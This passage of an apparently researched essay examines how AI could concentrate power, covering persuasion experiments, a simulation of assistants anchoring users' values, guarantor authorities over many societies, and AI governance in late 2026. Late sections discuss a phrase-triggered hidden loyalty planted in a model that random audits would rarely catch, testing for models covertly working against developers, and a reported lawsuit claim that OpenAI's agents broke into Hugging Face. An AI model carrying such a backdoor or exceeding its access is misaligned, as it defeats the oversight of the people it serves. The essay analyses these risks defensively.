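| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation in all | 9.7 |
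| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 to 14 |

The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. People were very bad at noticing which partners had made false claims.

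In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years.

These effects had mostly worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either.

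These results fall far short of designed consent. The participants were volunteers who had one conversation at a time, typically for about 15 minutes, and then went back to hearing other opinions. The conversations shifted their views on one policy but presumably not their basic wants. A digital authority could talk to everyone every day and silence other voices, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. The study does point to a danger that exists already, that whoever controls the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to them.

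A simulation looks further ahead. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal AI assistant. An assistant learns its user's values from the past and pulls her back towards them, while her experience of a changing society pulls her forward. If society changes at a steady speed *v*, her values end up trailing behind it by

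lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she learns from experience. In an extension of the model, she also sees part of the world through the assistant. The table uses the model's default values for the other quantities (v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05).

| Assistant's pull (α) | Share of the world she sees through it | Lag |
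|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | None | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.98 |

For comparison, most of the sudden upheavals in the simulation have a size of 0.8. So a fairly weak assistant that filtered nearly everything she saw could leave her further out of step than a social upheaval would.

She wouldn't notice, because in all four rows her values stay within 0.02 of the assistant's picture of them. In the model, people trust an assistant that matches them, so she would keep using it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. An observer could learn as little from her steady use about whether the assistant was good for her as we can learn from departure rates about a designed population.

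Another version of the model is closer to a ruler who shapes what people want, because the developer gives every assistant the same fixed values. Suppose two groups live in conditions that would lead one to a value of +1 and the other to −1, and the developer's value is 0. If the assistants give the developer's values as much weight as the user's, and the other settings stay the same, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet.

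All of this follows from assumptions. The study had no human participants, and the researchers chose the strength of the assistant's pull rather than measuring it. They also assume that society is moving in the right direction, though they acknowledge that an anchor to older values might protect people if society were becoming crueller. Even the developer's pull only competes with what people learn from their own lives, whereas a designer who chose a person's wants from the start would have no such competition.

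### Testing whether consent is genuine

If contentment and low departure rates can mislead, we need other ways to find out whether people really consent to an authority. One way is to show them the alternatives. The directors could let 200 residents read foreign newspapers and talk freely with people from the far towns. This would be easy to do, and it would help anyone who stays only because she has never heard of anywhere else. It would help the baker less if her wants had already adapted to the life she has, since she might read about the far towns and have no wish to go there.

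A trial would be more revealing. Suppose the 200 each spend a year in a far town, with their homes and jobs kept for them so that it isn't only the desperate who go. If 60 of them decide to stay there, although nobody in the valley had applied to leave, many of their neighbours' wants have probably adapted too. But living elsewhere may also change what a person values. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people in ways they can't foresee. It would then be unclear whether to trust a person's judgment from before the year away or after it.

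People could also consult advisers whom the directors neither pay nor control. An adviser could help the baker work out where her wants came from and whether she still endorses them once she knows. This directly addresses Lukes's problem, but the adviser would also have influence over her. If he used an AI as persuasive as those in the experiments, he might replace the directors' opinions with his own, so she would be safer consulting two advisers who disagreed.

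A good procedure would probably combine all three, with the trial as the most informative part. But they are much better at exposing false consent than at proving that consent is real. If all 200 residents read the newspapers, spent their year away, listened to both advisers and came home happy, that could mean either that the valley is an excellent place to live or that somebody designed them to come home happy.

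Telling these apart would require examining how their wants were formed, or comparing them with similar people whom the directors had not designed. Neither would be possible if the directors controlled the records and had designed everyone. People would therefore need to decide who may design minds, and who may inspect the designs, before everyone had been designed not to object.

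## Many societies protected by one authority

The baker can leave only while the directors keep the road open, and if the directors began to design the valley's children, nobody inside the valley could stop them. An authority above the directors could keep the road open even if they wanted to close it, and could inspect how they shape people's minds. A *guarantor* is such an authority, whose task is to keep many societies at peace and their members free to move between them. Several writers have proposed something like it as a compromise between a divided world, which may go to war, and a single government with one set of rules for everyone. No guarantor exists, so the debate relies on models and imagined cases.

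### The case for a single authority

Suppose the valley and its neighbour each spend 10 million a year on armed drones. Both would be better off if neither did, but either one would expect to lose 30 million to raids if it disarmed alone. Neither trusts the other's promises, so both keep paying. An authority that could inspect both valleys and punish cheating would save each of them 10 million a year and could prevent a war.

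Bostrom holds that any kind of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Another example he gives is a race to colonise space, which might burn up resources that everyone could have used. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts such a race if no singleton exists. A singleton might also prevent one state or clique from gaining a decisive technology and using it to take from everyone else. And it could change which kinds of beings thrive, if competition would otherwise favour those with bleak lives.

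Bostrom later gave a more alarming reason in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could have closed their physics departments, but scientists elsewhere would have discovered the method. Governments could also have confiscated glass and batteries, though probably only after several cities had been destroyed. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance, without glass or electricity.

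The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has these features:

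- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

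Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000. If the police stopped 99.9% of 8,000 attackers, eight would still succeed. Ordinary policing would therefore not be enough, but Bostrom describes a surveillance system that might be. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, AI classifies what they are doing, and an officer looks at anything suspicious. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

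Every state would have to take part. If one country refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, somebody there might make a plague that killed billions elsewhere. Bostrom compares even an otherwise well-governed country that refused to a failed state that shelters terrorists. A world authority could compel such a country to cooperate and could also make states give up weapons that favour whoever strikes first, which better policing at home would not achieve.

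Waiting until such a weapon appeared might leave too little time, because the surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might last only days or hours. States could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, though Bostrom concedes that even an idle system might make oppression more likely.

Bostrom's argument shows what the world would need if such a technology existed, not that one does or will exist. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance. More limited measures could also help with some dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needed their own machine. Bostrom reaches no verdict on whether the world should move towards mass surveillance and global governance, because his paper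 sets aside most of the arguments against them.

### If the single authority goes bad

Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. In a divided world, a country with ruinous policies may fall behind its rivals or lose its people to them. Another state may intervene, foreign inventions may reach it, and its citizens can see a better example in a neighbouring country. None of this would help people under a bad singleton. A world government committed to a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could show a better way.

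Whether a single authority is worth the risk depends on how likely it is to become a tyranny and how bad the catastrophes it prevents would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without an authority the world faces a 10% chance each century of a catastrophe whose effects last 100 years. Over ten thousand years, this would cause about 1,000 bad years on average. An authority would prevent all these catastrophes but might become a tyranny that lasted the whole ten thousand years. If a year of tyranny is as bad as a year of catastrophe, the authority is the better choice only if its chance of becoming a tyranny is below 10%. If people could recover from a catastrophe in 20 years, that chance would have to be below 2%. But if a catastrophe might kill everyone, a much larger risk of tyranny could be worth taking. Nobody knows the real figures, so people who agree about everything else can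 reasonably disagree about whether to accept such an authority.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies inside it. A guarantor would make this its main purpose.

### Nozick's framework

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the most precise account of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He begins with a thought experiment in which you can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. Each inhabitant can stay, or imagine a different world and move there, and the people in that world can do the same. Nozick calls a world an *association* if all its rational inhabitants may leave it for any other such world they can imagine. If some of them may not, he calls it an *east-berlin*. An association is *stable* if none of its members can imagine another association that they would rather belong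 to and that they believe would be stable.

If you imagined a world where you were king and exploited everybody, your subjects would all move to a similar world without you. More generally, an association can't be stable if some of its members would each be better off leaving to form their own.

Nozick then works out what terms each person could get. If the members of a town value their life together at 100 without the baker and 130 with her, they gain 30 by having her and would give up anything less than that to keep the gain. If they offer her only 10, another town that values her equally can offer 15, and a third can offer 20. Because people can imagine any number of towns, the offers rise to about 30, which is her *marginal contribution*, the difference she makes to everyone else. Nozick compares the towns to firms competing for a worker. Towns treat their members well because they would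 otherwise lose what those members contribute.

The thought experiment would fail if people could design one another. Someone could imagine a world full of slaves who wanted above all to serve him and so would never choose to leave. Nozick therefore forbids people to describe a world's inhabitants in ways they know will make those inhabitants prefer that world to any other. A real guarantor might need a similar rule about designing minds, and the power to inspect whoever designs them.

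The real-world equivalent would be a wide range of communities that people could join if the members agreed, leave if they wished, and shape as they liked. Nozick thinks people differ too much for one kind of community to suit them all. Even if one kind could, he doubts that anyone could design it in advance. He would rather let people try many kinds and abandon those that disappoint them. A central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle their disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. He claims that this framework is equivalent to a *minimal state*, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else.

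Nozick admits that real people face burdens in moving and may not know what other communities are like. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains why this matters. People in the thought experiment stay in a stable association because they can't imagine a better one, but people in a real town may stay because somebody forces them to or because moving would be too hard. So stability is good evidence that a community suits its members only if they are free to leave and can do so without any burden. Bader defines a *meta-utopia* as a framework in which every association is utopian by this standard. He examines three arguments by which Nozick might support the minimal state and concludes that none establishes what Nozick wanted.

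### When a person contributes almost nothing

Towns compete for members only if those members contribute something. If machines baked all the bread, the other members might value life in the town at 100 with or without the baker. Her marginal contribution would be zero, and no town would offer her anything to join. If housing and feeding her lowered that value to 95, her contribution would be −5, and a town that considered only its own gain would refuse her. She would have the right to leave but nowhere to go. This is an inference from Nozick's model, not something he claimed.

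Nozick's theory allows for better outcomes. He notes that membership can benefit a person much more than it burdens the other members, as when she enjoys living among them. If machines made food and housing very cheap, a town might need only a little goodwill to accept her. People also contribute more than their work. Her friends may want her nearby, and Nozick expects stable associations to contain people who enjoy one another's different talents.

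A community could also agree to share everything equally. But everyone would have to accept this, since anyone who preferred another rule could leave to join people who used it. The owners of the machines would have the most to gain from leaving. If they took the machines with them, the people who stayed would have little left to share.

Property could protect people whose work had lost its value. If the baker and her neighbours owned enough land and machines, they could form a town of their own even if nobody else wanted them. A guarantor that protected only movement and peace would not give them that property. Whether Nozick's competition still helped people after AI had taken over their work would depend largely on what they owned by then, or on how generous property owners were.

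### The Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander imagined the guarantor's work in more detail in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He begins with a problem for liberal societies. People's choices affect the culture that others live in, as when cigarette advertising leads more people to smoke. But if the government may ban anything that harms society indirectly, each group will try to ban what it dislikes about the others.

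His solution is to let people live among those who share their rules. A wizard reveals an archipelago that nobody had noticed and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives set up communities that permit only wholesome films, and social justice activists set up communities where nobody uses slurs. People who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts at work.

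A united government, UniGov, has these duties:

- It prevents wars between communities, with an army that they all fund.
- It stops communities from harming others from a distance, for example by heating the climate.
- It makes sure that no community has to receive media it doesn't want.
- It gives a free ticket out to anyone who asks at one of its embassies, and destroys communities that try to hold people back.
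- It enforces strict laws on raising children, and its representatives teach every child about the other communities.
- It discourages people from using a community's expensive schools and then moving away to avoid its taxes, by taxing them more in their new homes.
- It runs a capital city that admits anyone.

Alexander accepts that people shouldn't have to leave their homes to escape oppression. But where nobody has managed to end the oppression, he thinks being able to leave is a large gain. He calls the arrangement a fantasy, and it starts from unusually lucky conditions. The islands are empty, unlike the reefs and lagoons where people have tried to found new societies, and the wizard doesn't want to rule. UniGov's citizens are also proud of it, so Alexander doesn't have to explain what they could do if it turned against them.

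### Hard cases for a guarantor

To see how much power a guarantor would need, suppose the ten towns become separate societies of 2,000 people each, and a guarantor keeps the roads between them open.

A girl may never ask to leave a town where parents teach their children that everyone outside is wicked. The guarantor would therefore need the power to enter the town, teach her about the alternatives and perhaps overrule her parents. Its teachers would have to decide what counts as a fair description of those alternatives. In the Archipelago, the list of communities that children hear about always begins with UniGov's own capital, as an inoffensive option for people with no preference. That may be sensible, but a guarantor that teaches every child could easily favour itself. Using teachers from several towns could reduce this danger. Nozick also thought that children must learn about other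 ways of life, but he recognised that some parents would object and did not solve the problem.

If another town started to build missiles, it would need factories, which inspectors could probably find with satellite pictures and occasional visits. But Bostrom's argument implies that if students could make a plague in a kitchen, the guarantor might have to watch every kitchen. It then could not allow any society that people had joined for privacy. The range of societies it could allow would therefore depend on how easy the worst weapons were to make.

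A third town tortures people who break its religious rules. A right to leave does little for a prisoner who can't reach an embassy, so the guarantor would need the power to enter cells and speak to people alone. It could interview all 2,000 residents once a year by seeing eight each working day, but a woman arrested the day after her interview might wait a year for the next one. Some victims might also say they wanted to stay, and if the guarantor banned torture anyway, it would be writing part of every town's criminal law.

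Nozick noticed that even ordinary punishment complicates the right to leave. If convicts may leave whenever they like, a town cannot punish a thief who would rather go, but if they may not, it can keep anyone it wants by convicting them of something. To prevent this, the guarantor would need the power to review convictions, and the baker's appeal against her fine might end up in its court.

The fourth town floods the others with AI-written messages to win converts. To stop it, the guarantor would need the power to block messages, or to enforce each town's decision about what to let in. Alexander lets every community decide how much contact it has with the rest, but a town's leaders could use this to hide that life is better elsewhere. The guarantor would have to let information through while stopping manipulation, which is hard because the same message can both inform and manipulate.

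Finally, suppose a hundred people leave their towns and no town will admit them. The guarantor could order each town to take ten, but that would override the towns' right to choose their members, which lets people who share a way of life live by it together. Or it could tax the towns and run a refuge, like UniGov's capital. The towns might prefer this, but the refuge's residents would depend on the guarantor for everything and have nowhere else to go. If most people's contributions fell close to zero, the refuge could eventually hold much of the population.

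Some people who leave might be dangerous. A biologist, for example, might leave because her town had stopped her from experimenting on deadly viruses. A refuge that had to admit her would need the power to search her rooms or keep her away from laboratories. She could then live in a different town, but she still couldn't do the experiments she had left home to do.

### The authority nobody can leave

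Suppose 200 people want to settle somewhere the guarantor's inspectors can't reach. The guarantor can't be sure whether they just dislike inspections or are planning to make a plague. If one mistake could kill millions, it has a good reason to stop them all. The vulnerable world argument is therefore both the strongest case for having a guarantor and the guarantor's strongest reason to let nobody leave.

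People could therefore leave any society except the one formed by the guarantor and everyone under it. Nozick relied on competition to restrain badly run societies, which would lose members and could learn from better neighbours. Competition wouldn't restrain a badly run guarantor, because it would have no neighbours and nobody could leave it. For anyone who would rather live in a world without the guarantor, the arrangement resembles what Nozick called an "east-berlin", a world that some of its inhabitants aren't allowed to leave. Nozick didn't apply the term this way, and he might have replied that the framework isn't itself an association, but the people inside it still couldn't leave.

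He recognised that controlling a central authority was an important and difficult problem, but left it aside because he had nothing special to add to what others had written about federations, decentralisation and checks and balances. Those safeguards developed under governments that needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. A guarantor whose work was done by AI might need none of them. If nobody could override its decisions on force and essential services, it would be a digital authority, however many ways of life it allowed. On the republican view, it would then dominate everyone.

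### A narrow remit

One answer is to give the guarantor only a few tasks, such as preventing war and keeping the roads open. Bostrom's argument partly supports this. Concern about a vulnerable world is a reason to let an authority stop acts that almost everyone condemns and resolve disputes that could devastate civilisation, but not to let it settle anything else.

But an authority with only a few tasks can still need many powers. To protect the right to leave, the guarantor in the ten towns had to teach children, enter prisons, review convictions and control messages, and somebody also had to run the refuge. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that Kukathas denies that Nozick's framework is equivalent to a minimal state, and these cases suggest the same. Removing the extra powers would make the guarantor safer, but some people would then be unable to leave.

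A remit also limits only what the guarantor is supposed to do. An army that can destroy a town for holding people back can destroy it for some other reason. If nobody else can interpret and enforce the remit, the guarantor can decide what "keeping the roads open" requires.

### Divided guarantors

The towns could instead create several guarantors, so that none could act alone. Suppose there are three, each with a 5% chance of supporting an abusive order and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a necessary one. If they decide independently, the overall chance of each error depends on how many have to agree.

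| Who must agree | Chance that an abusive order goes ahead | Chance that they block a necessary order |
|---|---|---|
| A single guarantor | 5% | 10% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring two of the three guarantors to agree looks much better than relying on one, and requiring all three would often leave the towns unprotected. But these figures hold only if the guarantors judge independently. If they all ran the same AI model, they might make the same mistake at the same time. They could also agree to share power and back one another in ruling the towns.

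Each guarantor would need enough force to stop the other two from ignoring the agreement, and this could start the kind of arms race that a guarantor is supposed to prevent. They could reduce this danger by dividing the work, so that only one commanded troops, while another carried out inspections and the third ran the embassies. But whoever commanded the troops could probably seize the other two offices.

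Another possibility is to give each guarantor its own territory and let people move between territories. That would restore some competition, at least while the guarantors wanted more people. It would offer less protection against a weapon that anyone could make, because one careless guarantor could let somebody build it.

### Revocable mandates

The towns might also limit the guarantor to ten-year terms, renewed only if six of the ten towns voted for it. The vote would give them a say, but they would also need a way to remove a guarantor that lost and refused to leave. A post on LessWrong argues that a global tyranny with advanced surveillance should be able to withstand popular revolutions. It suggests that such a regime might instead improve from within, as the Soviet Union and China did after Stalin and Mao died. An authority run by AI might not change in this way, because the AI might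 never die.

The towns could keep forces of their own. If each had 10 units of force and the guarantor had 55, the guarantor could defeat any five of them together but would lose to six. It could then stop most wars, and a majority of the towns could still remove it. This balance would be attractive if it lasted, but the guarantor could attack the towns one at a time, read their messages before they united, or secretly build something that let it win however many towns united. Six towns could also unite to rob the other four, and the guarantor would be too weak to stop them.

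If the towns kept enough force to remove a bad guarantor, they could also use it to defy a good one. They could probably accept that risk if the worst weapons were hard to make. But if a single town could kill everybody, they would have to choose between disarming completely and living with the danger. The guarantor's mandate would also be hardest to revoke when people were most afraid, because they might prefer a guarantor they distrusted to a month without one.

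### How open the borders should be

A guarantor would have to decide how freely people and ideas should move, even if nobody needed to fear it. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, suggests that this depends on *cultural integrity* and *membrane permeability*. Cultural integrity is how well a society keeps its way of life as newcomers arrive and children grow up. Membrane permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Together they give four possible futures.

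| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: societies stay different, but nobody can move between them | Meta-utopian uplift: many cultures last, and people move freely |
| **Low integrity** | Cultural collapse: societies lose their identities and can't build new ones | Mono-cultural takeover: one culture replaces all the others |

Open borders can end diversity without anyone using force. Suppose that each year 2% of the people who still follow the other nine towns' ways of life adopt those of the largest town, and nobody goes back. After a century, the nine cultures would keep only about 13% of their followers. The guarantor would have no crime to punish, because each person chose freely. Ramsahoye expects AI to make this outcome more likely, either because it helps one power spread its values or because the most contagious ideas displace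 others without anybody intending it.

Closed borders can also end diversity. If a closed society's schools and customs decay, nobody outside can help revive them. Ramsahoye imagines a dark age in every society at once, lasting millions of years. Closed societies with strong cultures would stay different, but the baker would have to spend her life in the one she was born into. Ramsahoye would consider this loss of movement a serious fault even if every society were pleasant.

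In the best corner of the table, Ramsahoye wants borders open enough for free movement but protected enough to prevent a hostile takeover. Some authority would have to decide how open that is. Ramsahoye proposes an "Internet Government", a virtual parliament in which AI systems represent the different cultures. This might help small cultures be heard, but whoever controlled the AI representatives could also control the parliament. The table sorts possible futures but gives no evidence about how likely each one is.

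People may also disagree about whether losing diversity is bad in itself. In Bader's reading of Nozick, having a variety of communities matters only because people want different things, so if everyone came to prefer one way of life, a single kind of community would be right for them. Ramsahoye would still regret losing values that people might have discovered later. The two views are easier to reconcile if an AI system persuaded everyone to prefer the same way of life, because their preferences would then be poor evidence that the surviving culture was best for them.

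### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes a related aim he calls *viatopia*, a stage at which a society hasn't settled where it is going but is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible. Pursuing it doesn't require anyone to know what the best society would be like. He suggests that a society could seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that a good education will help.

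He contrasts this with trying to build a perfect society straight away, which has a poor record, and with solving only the most urgent problem each time, which he thinks would give too little guidance if superintelligent AI brought many huge problems at once. He also wants to keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values and let better arguments win over time. He offers this list as provisional, and it leaves open what institutions would be needed.

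A guarantor over many societies might be one way to reach viatopia. The societies could try different ways of life, and people could compare the results before settling anything permanently. But viatopia is a stage on the way to something else, whereas Nozick would keep his framework voluntary permanently. A society could also be in viatopia without a guarantor, if it had some other way to keep the peace and preserve its options.

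MacAskill's list includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. This is reasonable, because a viatopia that was easy to overthrow wouldn't be much use. But it raises the difficulty with the guarantor again. The valley's directors could promise to rule only until people had worked out what kind of society they wanted, and they might mean it. If only the directors could decide when that time had come, they might still be ruling two generations later.

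## How alternatives can be kept open

Once only the directors can decide when their rule ends, the towns have little to bargain with, so the towns would have to set up most safeguards earlier, while the mayors can still refuse a contract and the police can still leave the station without the company's help.

### Keeping a fallback

The ten towns let their power plants decay because upkeep looked like a waste of money. Suppose they had instead shared the cost of maintaining the eight plants that would supply the 40 units they need. On the earlier figures, this would cost 8 million a year, while a long blackout would cost the towns 500 million.

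| Chance of a cut-off in a year | Average yearly loss without the plants | Result of paying for upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 million | 5.5 million worse off |
| 1% | 5 million | 3 million worse off |
| 1.6% | 8 million | No difference |
| 5% | 25 million | 17 million better off |
| 10% | 50 million | 42 million better off |

The reserve is worth its cost if the chance of a cut-off is above 1.6% a year. That chance should be the risk the towns would face without the plants, because working plants make a cut-off less likely. Suppose the chance is 5% without the plants and 0.5% with them. After twenty years without a cut-off, even a careful treasurer might estimate the chance at 0.5%, calculate that the reserve loses 5.5 million a year, and wrongly recommend closing it.

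A reserve also helps in ordinary bargaining. If the towns could generate their own power for 3 million a year more than the company charges, the company couldn't raise its prices by much more than that. Without plants of their own, the towns would probably pay an extra 20 million if the company demanded it.

These figures assume that every plant starts when the towns need it. If each has a 5% chance of failing, all eight will start only 66% of the time. If the towns kept ten plants in working order, at least eight would start about 99% of the time, and the extra two would cost another 2 million a year. The towns should also practise, perhaps by running on their own plants for a day every few months, with human clerks handling payments and human judges hearing urgent cases. A drill would show who has forgotten the procedure and whether the plants' controls need the company's software.

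### Taking records to another supplier

Most customers of a cloud company cannot afford to keep a second system on standby, so they rely on being able to switch suppliers. *Data portability* means customers can take their records with them, and *interoperability* means another supplier's system can work with those records.

The European Union's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. Under the version adopted in 2023, a provider can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The provider can charge customers no more than its own costs for the switch until January 2027, when switching charges are banned.

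Market shares are poor evidence of whether customers use these rights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could keep their large combined share of Europe's cloud market even if customers often moved among the three, or got better terms by threatening to move.

A right to switch within a few months protects customers from a supplier that becomes expensive, but not from one that disconnects them tomorrow. It also covers only part of what the towns depend on. They could move their payment records and court files to another system, but their patrol cars would still start only on the company's signal. They would also need a court that could make the company hand over the files, and they wouldn't have one if the company ran the courts.

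### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is harder to take away because its developer can't switch off a copy the towns have already downloaded, though it can stop publishing newer versions. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

A four-month lag hardly matters to a town that wants AI to keep accounts and sort court cases, but it could matter a great deal in a conflict with whoever has the newest model. If the amount of work the best AI can do doubles every four months, someone four months behind can do half as much. If progress sped up so that the amount doubled every month, someone with the same lag could do only a sixteenth as much.

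The towns would need their own hardware too, and few companies supply it. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more countries can run AI themselves. These countries would still have to buy the chips, but chips already delivered keep working. An embargo would therefore hurt them slowly and give them time to adjust, whereas the owner of a rented server could cut them off overnight.

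Publishing a model also gives it to people who want to make a plague, and they can remove its safeguards, which is a good reason not to publish everything. 80,000 Hours favours sharing the most capable AI widely when that is safe. When wide sharing isn't safe, it suggests giving access to several trusted parties, such as auditors and the US Congress, so that no one has far stronger AI than everyone else.

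### Making a seizure harder

Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, expects automation to remove "implicit guardrails", such as employees who refuse an order or report it to the public. Written rules and technical checks would then have to provide the same protection.

For example, the towns could build the patrol system so that it carries out a major action only after a judge, a mayor and the police chief all sign for it. Somebody would have to define "major". If a mass arrest needs three signatures but a single arrest needs one, the directors could have all ten mayors arrested one at a time. They might also alter the software that counts the signatures, so changes to it would need three signatures as well. Even then, the rule would protect the towns very little if all three signers followed the advice of the company's AI.

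80,000 Hours also proposes training AI to follow the law. A patrol car trained this way would refuse to arrest a mayor without a warrant, whoever gave the order. If all 100 cars ran the same model, they would probably all refuse. But if the directors appoint the judge, they can quickly get a warrant, and if they control the legislature, they can abolish the warrant requirement. The cars would then arrest the mayors lawfully. To prevent this, the cars would need a way to recognise a decree that isn't valid law, which courts have often struggled to do after a coup.

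The towns could also divide the patrols, with each mayor commanding ten cars. A plotter who controlled one town's cars would then face ninety others. But if one company updates every car's software, a hidden change could turn all 100 against the towns at once. To keep the fleets truly separate, the towns would need different models and separate updates, which ten small towns might find too expensive.

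Audits might catch a hidden loyalty, though testing alone probably wouldn't. Suppose an engineer has made the system serve him whenever an order contains a certain phrase, and one random test in a billion would include it. An auditor who ran a million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the loyalty. She would have a better chance if she could also study the training data, the record of who changed the model, and the model's internal calculations.

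An auditor also has to know whose intentions to check the model against. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo Research, a safety organisation, assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That test is useful for detecting a disloyal model or the work of a rogue engineer. But a model might pass if the company's own leaders had planted a loyalty to themselves in it, because it would be doing what its developers intended.

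Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI to oversee the government's AI, with people still in charge. The mayors' clerk might read twenty of the system's rulings a day, while an AI could read them all and send her the unusual ones. This would help only if the mayors' AI came from a supplier other than the company. It also matters who oversees the company. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government control of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials to do so.

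Nobody has tested these proposals against a serious attempt to seize power. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its whole list might solve only part of the problem, and that people in authority might remove a safeguard once it became inconvenient.

### Expiry dates and protected rules

If a power lasts until somebody repeals it, the directors can keep it by blocking the repeal. An expiry date, like the one the towns might set for a guarantor, means the directors must win a vote to renew the power. The towns could, for example, let the system run the courts for only five years at a time.

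But an expiry date is useful only if the towns have another way to run their courts. Without one, they will renew the mandate whatever they think of the directors.

Legislators can also make the mistake of putting an expiry date on oversight rather than on the power it is meant to check. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft AI bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have inspected the largest developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Developers that broke the rules could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The companies' power had no time limit, but the audit duty would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, so anyone who wanted to end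 the audits would only have had to delay the vote.

The directors could also repeal the renewal vote. To prevent this, the towns might require eight of the ten towns to approve any change to the charter, and to approve it again two years later. Fear would probably spread through all ten towns at once, so the two-year wait might protect them better than the large majority. The rule should still be possible to change, so that mistakes in it can be corrected. Somebody other than the directors must also be able to enforce it.

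### What was binding in late 2026

In the United States, most of the binding rules on advanced AI come from the states. California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) have passed safety laws for the developers of the most capable models. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Courts can also still overrule AI companies, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general claimed that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

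Congress has passed nothing comparable. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in December that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

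The main dispute is about whether states could go further. The July version would have stopped them from imposing new duties on developers in some of the same areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive. The industry wants one national standard because fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. But a mistake in a single standard would apply everywhere, and no state could show that a different rule worked better.

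President Trump, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

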